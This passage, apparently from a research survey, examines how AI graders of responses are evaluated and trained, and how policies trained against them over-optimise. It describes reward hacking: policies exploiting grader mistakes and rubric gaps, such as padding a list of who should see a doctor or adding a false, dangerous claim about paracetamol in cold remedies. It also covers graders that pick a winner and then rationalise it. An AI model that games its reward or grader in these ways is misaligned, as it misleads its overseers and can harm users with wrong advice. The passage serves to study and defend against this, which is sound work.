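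1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on a pair into separate points and drops vague ones, such as a bare statement that one response is better.
2. The grader lists five reasons of its own, most important first, and gives its verdict.
3. Another model scores how well each of the grader's reasons matches each human point, from 0 (missed, contradicted or only vaguely mentioned) to 1 (the same point with the same evidence).
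4. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a broad remark can't earn credit for several.

The result for one pair is

share recovered = highest total score from one-to-one matching / number of human points

and rationale consistency is the average over all pairs. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs, with between three and seven human points each.

In one of them, a user asked for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred response B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. The table shows which of the annotators' points each model found.

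| Annotators' point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product name, "Tips" | found | missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | found | missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | found | missed |

o3 recovered 75% of the human reasons and o3-mini recovered none. One reason o3-mini gave in B's favour was a heading that describes its adverts as under 100 characters, but o3-mini didn't count the characters. A response could earn the same credit by adding the heading, even if its adverts were over the limit.

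The last point in the table counts against B, the winner. Rationale consistency therefore measures whether a grader lists the points that people listed, and a grader could list them all without explaining why B wins overall. The points also depend on how the annotators interpreted the request. "Count limit 100" might mean words, and A's four adverts total fewer than 100 words. A grader that applied the limit to words would lose a point for a sensible interpretation.

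Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the points that people made. o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two had similar label accuracy. The choice of matching model made little difference, since scores from Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). This comparison would not detect a mistake that both matching models make.

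The paper calls making the right choice for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The phrase usually refers to a model that pretends to share its trainers' aims. Nothing in this test suggests that o3-mini was pretending, and it may have just checked less carefully.

### Right choices with the wrong reasons

A second measure tests only whether the explanation contains the decisive reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response sympathises and lists some advice, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The grader correctly prefers the first, but its reason is that a list is easier to scan, whereas the reason in the reference explanation is the response's empathy.

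Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as

spurious correctness = correct choices whose explanation misses the reference reasons / all correct choices

They also calculate a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the choice and the explanation are right. If a grader chooses correctly on 80 of 100 pairs, but its explanations for 20 of those 80 miss the reference reasons, its spurious correctness is 25% and its fidelity score is 60%. Here are some of the results on HelpSteer3.

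| Grader | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

These graders have similar label accuracy, but their rates of spurious correctness range from 6% to 59%. The highest rate is for RRM-32B, a model trained specifically for grading. Lai and colleagues conclude that reasoning before the verdict reduces spurious correctness. It did for GPT-5, Claude and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning on all three datasets they used.

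By this measure, GPT-5's explanations contain the decisive reason nearly nine times in ten, while the best score for rationale consistency is about 40%. The two measures set different standards. An explanation that gives only the most important of four human points covers 25% of them, but it would probably pass the test for spurious correctness.

All of these graders date from 2025, and newer ones may give better reasons.

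### Training on choices alone

Developers usually train a generative reward model by giving it a reward of 1 for choosing the response people preferred and 0 for choosing the other. Two explanations that reach the same choice earn the same reward, even if one is based on checking the daily limits and the other on counting bullet points. Training therefore does not favor the more laborious check.

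*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. Its grader lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The grader then turns the material differences into a rubric, judges both responses against it and chooses one. It first learned this procedure from worked examples, which explains its low starting figure in the table.

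| Study | Measure | Before this training | Choices only | Choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Wang and colleagues | Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Lai and colleagues | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Lai and colleagues | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
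| Chen and colleagues | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-8B | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

In four of the five rows, training on choices alone made the reasons worse. This decline wasn't visible in label accuracy, which rose from 74.1% to 75.5% for the 14-billion-parameter grader in the third row and from 74.5% to 75.1% for the grader in the last row. The exception is Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter grader, whose spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 but rose by one or two points on the other two datasets.

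Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label faults in the individual reasons. After the grader was trained on choices alone, 62% of its reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other, up from 18%. Reasons that mentioned only style also became more common, as did claims that nobody could check against the responses. The researchers suspect the grader often picks a winner first and then praises it.

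One-sided praise isn't always a bad reason. "B gives the daily limit of each drug" praises B without mentioning A, but it is the right reason to give under the painkiller rubric. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% when the training also rewarded reasons. This may be partly because GPT-5, which prepared the human points, was told to keep only those about problems and errors, so a grader could earn more reward by finding faults than by giving praise. Those instructions can't explain the rise in one-sided praise under training on choices alone, because that training never used the human points.

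### Rewarding the choice and the reasons together

All three teams use much the same remedy, which is to multiply two scores:

reward = score for the choice × score for the reasons

The first score is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Lai and colleagues also use 1 or 0 for the second score, so the grader gets a reward only if both its choice and its explanation are right. Chen and colleagues use the share of the reference reasons that the grader recovers as the second score.

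Wang and colleagues also want the best reasons to come first, so they use average precision, a measure from research on search engines:

average precision = sum of P(k) over every position k with a matching reason / number of human points

P(k) is the share of the grader's first k reasons that match a point that a person made. Suppose the pharmacists made two points and the grader lists three reasons. If the first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the second and third match, the score is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58.

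The reward needs to depend on both the reasons and the verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the grader learned to give verdicts that contradicted them, because the verdict had no effect on its reward. For example, it might explain that B has the daily limits and A doesn't, and then choose A.

Adding the two scores works less well than multiplying them, because a sum can reward a grader for plausible reasons that lead to the wrong choice. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, spurious correctness was 9.8% with the sum and 4.6% with the product. Label accuracy was 75.8% with the sum and 77.7% with the product.

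The product also gives GRPO a training signal when every attempt at a pair reaches the correct choice, because the scores for the reasons can still differ.

A grader could try to raise its reward by listing dozens of differences, some of which might match the reference reasons. Chen and colleagues therefore count only as many claims as there are reference reasons. When they removed this limit, the average number of differences the grader listed rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

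For the worked examples, the model that wrote each rubric saw the request and the list of differences but not the two responses, so it couldn't choose criteria to favor one of them. The trained grader lacks this protection because it sees both responses and writes the differences, the rubric and the verdict in one pass.

Rewarding graders for their reasons also made their choices more accurate. The next table compares the accuracy of graders that Wang and colleagues trained with the same procedure but two different rewards. JudgeBench tests graders on hard questions of knowledge and reasoning.

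| Grader | RM-Bench, choices only | RM-Bench, choices and reasons | JudgeBench, choices only | JudgeBench, choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar advantage for two other graders, which were rewarded partly for writing critiques that resembled human ones. For pairs without a human critique, it proposes using a learned model to supply that part of the reward.

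The gain from reasons isn't always large. On HelpSteer3, the 14-billion-parameter grader that Lai and colleagues trained had a label accuracy of 76.3% with reasons and 75.5% without them.

A grader trained on reasons gets more information about each pair than one trained on choices, because it can learn both that B won and that A lacks the daily limits. In the work by Lai and colleagues, much of this information came from Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model than the graders in training, so part of the improvement in these comparisons may come from copying a better grader.

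### Policies trained with these graders

Better reasons matter most to a developer if they lead to a better policy. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with each of two versions of their larger grader and tested both policies on Arena Hard v2, a successor to the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues studied.

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a grader | 12.6% | 41.1% |
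| Trained with the choices-only grader | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Trained with the grader rewarded for reasons too | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The seven-point gain in creative writing is well outside the reported margins of error, but on hard prompts the intervals for the two trained policies overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a strict word limit, that a careless grader overlooks.

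Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a policy with several graders and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The average was 53.9 before training.

| Size of grader | Untrained grader | Choices only | Choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Training the smaller grader on choices alone made it slightly less useful than leaving it untrained. Rewarding reasons helped at both sizes, but not on every task. With the smaller grader, it raised the policy's score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, from 84.3 to 89.2, but lowered its score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, from 30.3 to 26.9. The policy had scored 32.0 on IFBench before any of this training. The table gives one policy per grader, so some of the two-point differences in the averages could be luck.

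The policy results from Chen and colleagues are weaker evidence on whether rewarding reasons helps. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on ranked pairs of texts to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Training on pairs ranked by their grader raised a small Qwen model's average win rate from 40.3% to 48.7%. But training on pairs ranked by Skywork, a scalar reward model that states no reasons, raised it to 47.1%. The researchers didn't train a policy with the choices-only version of their own grader, which would have isolated the effect of the reasons.

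### The correlation between good reasons and good policies

Lai and colleagues argue that a grader's reasons predict how useful it will be in training. On HelpSteer3, a grader's fidelity score correlated at 0.95 with the average performance of the policy trained with it, while label accuracy correlated at only 0.37. If this held generally, a developer could choose a grader by checking its explanations, without training a policy with each candidate.

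The calculation seems to cover only seven graders: two untrained Qwen3 models, the four graders trained from them, and RRM-32B. RRM-32B is an outlier. Its label accuracy is about the same as Qwen3-14B's, but the policy trained with it got worse as the rewards it gave rose. The published averages for the other six graders give correlations of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for label accuracy.

Nearly all of the contrast between the two measures comes from one grader, RRM-32B. Its label accuracy looks fine, but it trained a poor policy, so a developer can't rely on label accuracy alone. The other six graders all descend from Qwen3, and every policy started from the same model, so it's unclear how well fidelity would predict results for graders from other families.

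### Who writes the reference reasons

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations that Lai and colleagues used. For HelpSteer3, it merged comments from several annotators and was told to accept their findings as true. The other two datasets record only which response won, so Gemini was given the correct choice and told to explain it, using minor factors such as tone if it found no important difference. Researchers worry about this same after-the-fact justification in graders. Of the three datasets, only HelpSteer3 can be used to test whether a grader gives the reasons that people gave.

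Gemini also judged whether each explanation matched the reference, and it scored best of the graders. On PPE-Preference, one of the datasets without human comments, its spurious correctness was just 1.6%, although its label accuracy of 62.7% was lower than RRM-32B's. GPT-5 and Claude also did well, so a bias toward its own explanations doesn't fully explain the ranking. But the gap between Gemini's 5.6% and GPT-5's 11.7% on HelpSteer3 may be due only to Gemini phrasing things the same way as grader and as judge.

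Human annotators judged whether 53 of Qwen3-14B's explanations agreed with the references, and Gemini's judgments closely matched theirs (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But Gemini had written the references, and the explanations came from another model, so this check couldn't reveal a bias in the references or in how Gemini judged its own explanations.

The figures from Chen and colleagues need similar caution because one Qwen model wrote the worked examples for training, another wrote the reference reasons for the test, and the grader was also a Qwen model. The grader's spurious correctness of 4.6% therefore isn't comparable with the 29.2% that Lai and colleagues report for their best grader.

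A more basic difficulty is that there can be several good reasons for one choice. Suppose painkiller response B also warns that many cold remedies contain paracetamol. One pharmacist might prefer B for that warning and another for the daily limits. If the reference mentions only the limits, a grader that cites the warning gets no credit for a good reason.

Lai and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but think it matters little in practice, because strong models rarely miss the reference reasons. Their reply is somewhat persuasive, since those models come from competing companies. But their finding shows that strong models agree with Gemini's summaries of the human comments, which is weaker than agreeing with the people. When Wang and colleagues counted the human points one by one, even the strongest models missed most of them.

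People also disagree among themselves, and the benchmarks leave out much of this disagreement. GPT-5 prepared the HelpSteer3 points under instructions to omit conflicting comments. For the creative writing test, Wang and colleagues kept only 207 of the 350 labelled pairs, removing those on which annotators disagreed. A grader that matches the remaining reasons has learned the parts of human judgement on which people agree.

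The grader may also have learned what one group of annotators tends to mention. Rewarding it for matching the reasons in HelpSteer3 raised rationale consistency by 0.121 on HelpSteer3, but by only 0.014 on creative writing, where other people had written the reasons. Training on choices alone lowered the creative writing score by 0.071, so the extra reward at least prevented a decline.

### Scoring an explanation without reference reasons

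In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) evaluate a grader's explanation without using reference explanations. Their method, DECERT, treats the explanation as an argument for the grader's verdict and gives it three scores, each from 0 to 1.

Soundness measures whether the stated facts are true and whether each conclusion follows from them. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. If the grader concludes that A is more complete because it gives the daily limits, but A doesn't give them, that false claim lowers the score of the conclusion.

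Coverage measures whether the grader's explanation addresses the important issues. Another model lists up to six of these issues from the request and the responses, without seeing the grader's explanation or verdict. A program then matches the grader's claims to the listed issues one to one. Unsound claims earn little credit, and more important issues count for more.

Decision support measures whether the stated findings are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest case, where each criterion is won, lost, tied or left open, the calculation is

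margin = weight won by the chosen response − weight lost by it − weight left open

decision support = (1 + margin) / 2

The painkiller rubric gives a weight of 0.5 to the basic answer, 0.3 to the daily limits and 0.2 to who should ask a doctor. Suppose a grader chooses B and says the responses tie on the first criterion, B wins on the second and A wins on the third. The margin is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so decision support is 0.55. If the grader mentions only the daily limits, the margin is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and decision support drops to 0.30. The omitted criteria count against the verdict because A might win on both.

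The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a very low score on one pulls the overall score down even when the other two are high. In one example, a question asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers about 6.62 hours, and response B makes a conversion error and answers about five minutes. Two explanations supported A, but one of them described five minutes as factually correct and favoured A mainly for its presentation. Both explanations got 1.0 for decision support, but the one with the factual error got 0.23 for soundness, while the other got 0.94.

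For training, Sun and colleagues collected eight judgements of each pair. If only some were correct, they trained the grader to prefer the best correct judgement to the worst wrong one. If all eight were correct, they trained it to prefer the best explanation to the worst, provided their scores differed enough.

The grader based on Qwen3-8B scored 76.2 on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5 for a version trained only on choices. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 67.0 and 63.3. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the Qwen grader kept its choice on 81.4% of HelpSteer3 pairs, up from 67.9% before training, although the training hadn't targeted order. The explanations also came closer to human ones, with average precision rising from 0.206 to 0.262 on the human reasons that Wang and colleagues had collected. This is encouraging because DECERT never used human reasons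 in training.

Sun and colleagues also retested the smaller R-Align grader, which scored 72.8 on RM-Bench and 48.6 on JudgeBench. Their own Qwen grader, trained only on choices, scored about the same, at 73.5 and 48.3. R-Align's better explanations didn't give it a clear lead in choosing the right response. The two graders had different training data, though, so this doesn't show that rewarding reasons failed.

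In another test, Sun and colleagues changed an important fact in one response in each of 1,000 pairs and checked whether the explanation changed to match. The Llama grader updated its assessment 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5% before training. This shows that the explanations follow the responses more closely after training, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish whether the explanations are faithful.

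Coverage is the weakest part of the method. The method uses GPT-4o-mini to list the important issues, but on 500 pairs with human annotations, it found only 29% of the issues that people had noted. An explanation can get full marks for coverage while leaving out most of those issues. In the painkiller case, if GPT-4o-mini overlooks the daily limits, a grader's coverage score won't drop for overlooking them too.

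## What happens when a model is trained against the grader

Most tests of graders use a fixed set of responses that weren't selected for their ratings, whereas training favours highly rated responses. GRPO makes a response more likely if the grader rates it above its group's average, whether the response is better or the grader overrated it.

Suppose a grader wrongly accepts "stick to the dose on the packet" as giving the daily limits in only 2% of the responses that say it. In a group of 16 such responses, the chance of at least one mistake is about 28%. The response that benefits gets a higher rating than its equals, so the policy writes more like it. If something in the wording caused the mistake, the error rate rises with each update, although the grader hasn't changed. The policy can't learn to trigger random mistakes, so a grader that repeats its mistakes is easier to exploit than one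 that makes them at random.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the problem as a gap between what the developer wants, r\*, and the rating, r̃:

gap(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Training raises r̃, but r\* can fall at the same time. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey adds that when very different responses get the same rating, the policy can settle on whichever kind is easiest to produce. Researchers call the result reward hacking or over-optimisation.

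The damage appears in training runs of several hundred updates, and light selection doesn't seem to cause it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the policy unchanged and had graders pick the best of several of its responses. A separate, larger grader scored the picks above a single response in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 responses to choose from and 17.2 points with 40.

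### A full score for a poor answer

A policy can also exploit the rubric even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose training produces response C, a new answer to the painkiller question. It tells the user that most adults may take both drugs, gives the correct daily limits and lists who should ask a doctor first. It scores 5 + 3 + 2 = 10.

But C names about forty groups of people, ending with "anyone who is unsure", so the list hardly helps a user decide whether to call a doctor. The limits come after six paragraphs on how the drugs work. C also claims that paracetamol in cold remedies doesn't count towards the limit, which is false and dangerous. Every verdict is right, the sum is right, and the rating would fall to 7, as it should, if an editor deleted the limits. Yet most pharmacists would prefer B, which gets 8.

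The long list meets the wording of the third criterion but not its purpose. The false claim loses no points because no criterion covers it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example from chemistry. Under one rubric, a response gets the full 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, even if it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility.

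In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the policy's responses with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it could not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

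A panel without a rubric applies its own standards, and a developer might reasonably disagree with it about length, but the loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this loss comes from what rubrics tend to reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that a response meets by containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. All three painkiller criteria are of the first type. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. This is a correlation, and the team didn't test whether a different balance of criteria would have prevented the decline.

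### Mistakes that grow with training

To study the grader's own mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubric fixed and looked only at criteria that the policy had newly learned to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, they calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

The table compares this with the grader's agreement with the panel on responses from the untrained policy.

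| Training grader | Agreement before training, medical | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Despite an agreement of 83%, by the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, most of the new credit went to criteria that all three panel models marked as failed. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint.

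The two graders made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when only part of a criterion was met, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a passage that was only roughly on topic. Accepting "stick to the dose on the packet" as a statement of the daily limits is a mistake of the second type, as is much of the vacuous credit that Fan and Yoon found.

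In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the same divergence with other models. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test responses every 20 steps. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. As with Fan and Yoon's panel, the second grader's strictness alone can't explain the fall. Yang and colleagues accept that Claude's errors might also change as the policy changes, which this test alone can't rule out.

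### Graders that reason and graders that don't

If a grader's mistakes are the problem, a grader that reasons before it rates might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this in a controlled experiment:

1. A large grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses from 0 to 9. Its scores served as the correct labels.
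2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 graders on the labels. Some learned to output only the score. Others first learned to imitate the large grader's written reasoning, then practised with a reward of 1 − (error)² / 81, where the error is the distance from the correct score.
3. They trained three policies with the smaller graders.
4. The large grader scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

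With graders that didn't reason, most policies eventually got the top rating of 9 from the grader they were trained against, while their scores from the large grader rose and then fell. Bigger graders delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the original policy prevented it. With reasoning graders, the policies' scores from the large grader kept rising. Some of these high scores came from responses that misled the graders, including a grader from another company's benchmark set-up that wasn't used in training.

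So the reasoning graders succeeded only by the experiment's own measure. A plausible explanation is that a small grader that imitates the large one's reasoning also learns its blind spots, so a response that exploits the small grader also exploits the large one. Graders trained with the reward alone, without imitating the large grader's reasoning, led to the same rise and fall as graders that didn't reason.

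The results also show that testing a grader on a fixed set of answers is of little use for predicting what happens when a model is trained against it. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha between each small grader and the large one, multiplied by 100.

| Small grader | Agreement with the large grader | Policies over-optimised, by the large grader's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | yes |
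| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned from rewards only | 86.0 | yes |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the large grader | 85.9 | no |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the large grader | 89.3 | no |

Policies trained against the grader with the highest agreement were over-optimised, while those trained against the grader with the lowest agreement were not. The second row is the most relevant to written grounds. There, the large grader wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the small grader was given that rubric both in its own training and when it was used to train the policy. The rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14B grader from 41.7 to 60.9, and that of a trained one by about two points, but the policies still went wrong.

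Graders that imitated the large grader's shortest reasoning, about 43 tokens per rating, led to worse over-optimisation than those that wrote about 200 tokens. On average, graders that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens did better than both.

### Whether better judgements give better policies

Zhang and colleagues changed how a grader gave its verdicts to look for a link between its quality and its usefulness in training. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions with each of two graders, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. With four test sets, this gave 16 comparisons for each change.

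They measured the quality of the verdicts in three ways. For accuracy, they compared the verdicts with the combined judgement of three stronger models. For stability, they repeated each call five times and checked whether the verdict stayed the same when the grader was told to be stricter or more lenient about evidence. For support, GPT-OSS-120B read the response, criterion, explanation and verdict, and decided whether the explanation justified the verdict. A "met" verdict needed reasons covering every part of the criterion, a "failed" verdict needed at least one missing part, and a vague explanation supported neither. They told the auditing model not to mark an explanation down just because it would have graded the response differently.

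One change replaced yes-or-no verdicts with a rating from 0 to 10 on each criterion. In seven of eight settings, the explanations supported the ratings less often than they had supported the verdicts. Accuracy also fell with GPT-OSS-20B. Yet the policies trained on ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues think this is because finer ratings left fewer responses with tied totals, which gave GRPO more differences to learn from. The evidence is thin, since a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 about 23% of the time, and accuracy for ratings isn't quite the same measure as accuracy for yes-or-no verdicts.

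The order of verdict and explanation made a clearer difference. In 12 of 16 comparisons, policies did best or equal best when the grader gave its verdict before its explanation. These included all eight comparisons with the weaker grader, possibly because writing inaccurate explanations first made its verdicts worse. Explanations written after the verdict also supported it more often in seven of eight settings, although they can't have influenced it. A developer who wants the rating to come from the stated reasons would have to give up some policy performance and some agreement between explanation and verdict.

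Judging all the criteria in one call, by contrast, made both the verdicts and the policies somewhat worse. Verdict accuracy fell in 7 of 8 settings, and the policies did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

Better or more consistent judgements therefore did not always go with better policies. Many of the differences are small, such as 0.269 against 0.261 on HealthBench. GPT-OSS-120B graded all the final tests, audited the explanations and helped set the accuracy labels, so any bias it has affects the whole comparison.

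### Who measures the gain

A gain in the training grader's ratings shows only that the policy has learned to get higher ratings. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a small run that shows how much the size of a gain can depend on the measure. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow complex instructions, using 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash graded responses on each criterion separately, and the reward was a weighted sum of those grades.

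The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. In over-optimisation the training score usually keeps rising, so something else, such as unstable updates, may have caused the fall.

| Measure | Before training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, on 81 validation prompts | 0.756 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, on newly written responses | – | 0.023 higher than before |
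| IFEval, checked by programs | – | higher, but not significantly |

The first gain is probably overstated, because Rao and Callison-Burch used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints and to measure its improvement. The second is compatible with no gain. They acknowledge this and add that the responses changed along with the grader, so the difference between the two gains can't be attributed to the grader alone.

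Programs that check answers are the safest of these measures, but they cover only some tasks. For medical advice, the nearest equivalent is human judgement, and none of these experiments used it to measure the gains from training. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest by checking their panel's verdicts on single criteria against those of medical and scientific experts. The panel models scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, similar to the agreement between human experts. This supports the panel's verdicts on criteria such as the daily limits, but is weaker evidence for its overall preference between two answers.

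### Changing the rubric during training

One defence is to add criteria during training as the policy starts to exploit gaps in the existing ones. For each prompt, Rezaei and colleagues have a model compare eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier one. The model turns the differences into new criteria, removes duplicates and adds the rest to the rubric before the next update. Comparing C with B, the model might add "counts paracetamol in cold remedies towards the limit", provided it identifies C's claim as false.

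They support this with a bound. If the true quality of a response is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, the error in each training update is at most

constant × total weight of the missing criteria

where the constant depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities react to its parameters. Each useful criterion lowers the bound, but nobody knows how much weight is still missing. In their experiments, the method beat fixed rubrics by up to 8%. The tests included GPQA, where the answers are known, as well as benchmarks that a model grades.

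When the rubric changes, the grounds for a rating change too. If C gets 10 today and 8 next week, each rating may follow from the rubric in force at the time, so an auditor needs to know which version applied. Fan and Yoon address this by having a model review each proposed rewording of a criterion. The model rejects a change that weakens a requirement, alters its severity or rewards generic wording, even if the change would make graders agree more often.

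Yang and colleagues leave the text unchanged and randomly drop criteria from the sum at each step. Their method scores all the responses in a group on the same remaining criteria and rescales the weights of those criteria to add up to 1. The random choice makes it harder for the policy to gain reward from a trick that satisfies one criterion every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score Claude gave the 8B policy between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The decline slowed but continued, and on science the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. The method made no difference for the smallest policy on medical questions.

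The method gives up consistency with the full rubric at each step. If it dropped the daily limits from the painkiller rubric, A would get 7/7 and B 5/7, the reverse of the intended order. Such reversals should average out over many steps. The method also always keeps at least three criteria, so it would not drop any from a rubric this short.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that neither changing rubrics nor adding criteria that penalise known faults shows a developer whether the policy is exploiting the grader. It introduces a testbed that gives graders known biases, so that researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

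### More graders, and graders kept out of training

Using several graders is an older defence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several scalar reward models on labels from a much larger one and combined their ratings so that a response needed high ratings from more than one model. This eliminated over-optimisation when the models were used only to pick the best of many responses. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computing resources needed by giving one model several output layers and using the lowest of their ratings.

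If one grader in three accepts "stick to the dose on the packet", the lowest rating for A is still the correct 0.7, but if all three accept it, the lowest rating is 1.0. Graders that make the same types of mistake, as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did, may well fail on the same answers. A panel can also do worse than its best member, as Pan and colleagues found. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels 60.4% of the time, but a majority vote between it and two weaker models matched them 57.1% of the time.

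Discarding responses on which graders disagree has the same limit. It removes a response that exploits one grader but keeps a response like C, which every grader correctly scores 10. In *Judging the Judges*, this method improved the HealthBench score, though one of the training graders also graded that test.

The remaining defence is to keep a separate grader out of training and stop when its scores fall. Yang and colleagues could afford to do this only occasionally, because Claude cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The grader also has to be fully separate. In the experiment with reasoning graders, the large grader never rated the policy during training, but it had supplied the labels and the reasoning, and its scores gave no warning. A developer who uses a separate grader to decide when to stop also needs fresh prompts, and preferably another grader, to measure the final gain.

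Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper stopping signal that needs no second grader. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then calculates how probable the policy finds the same responses without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without being prompted. In all four main runs, its correlation with the panel's ratings was between 0.91 and 0.97. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, while GPT-4o-mini's own ratings kept rising. But the gap depends on the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal C's false claim that paracetamol in cold remedies doesn't count.
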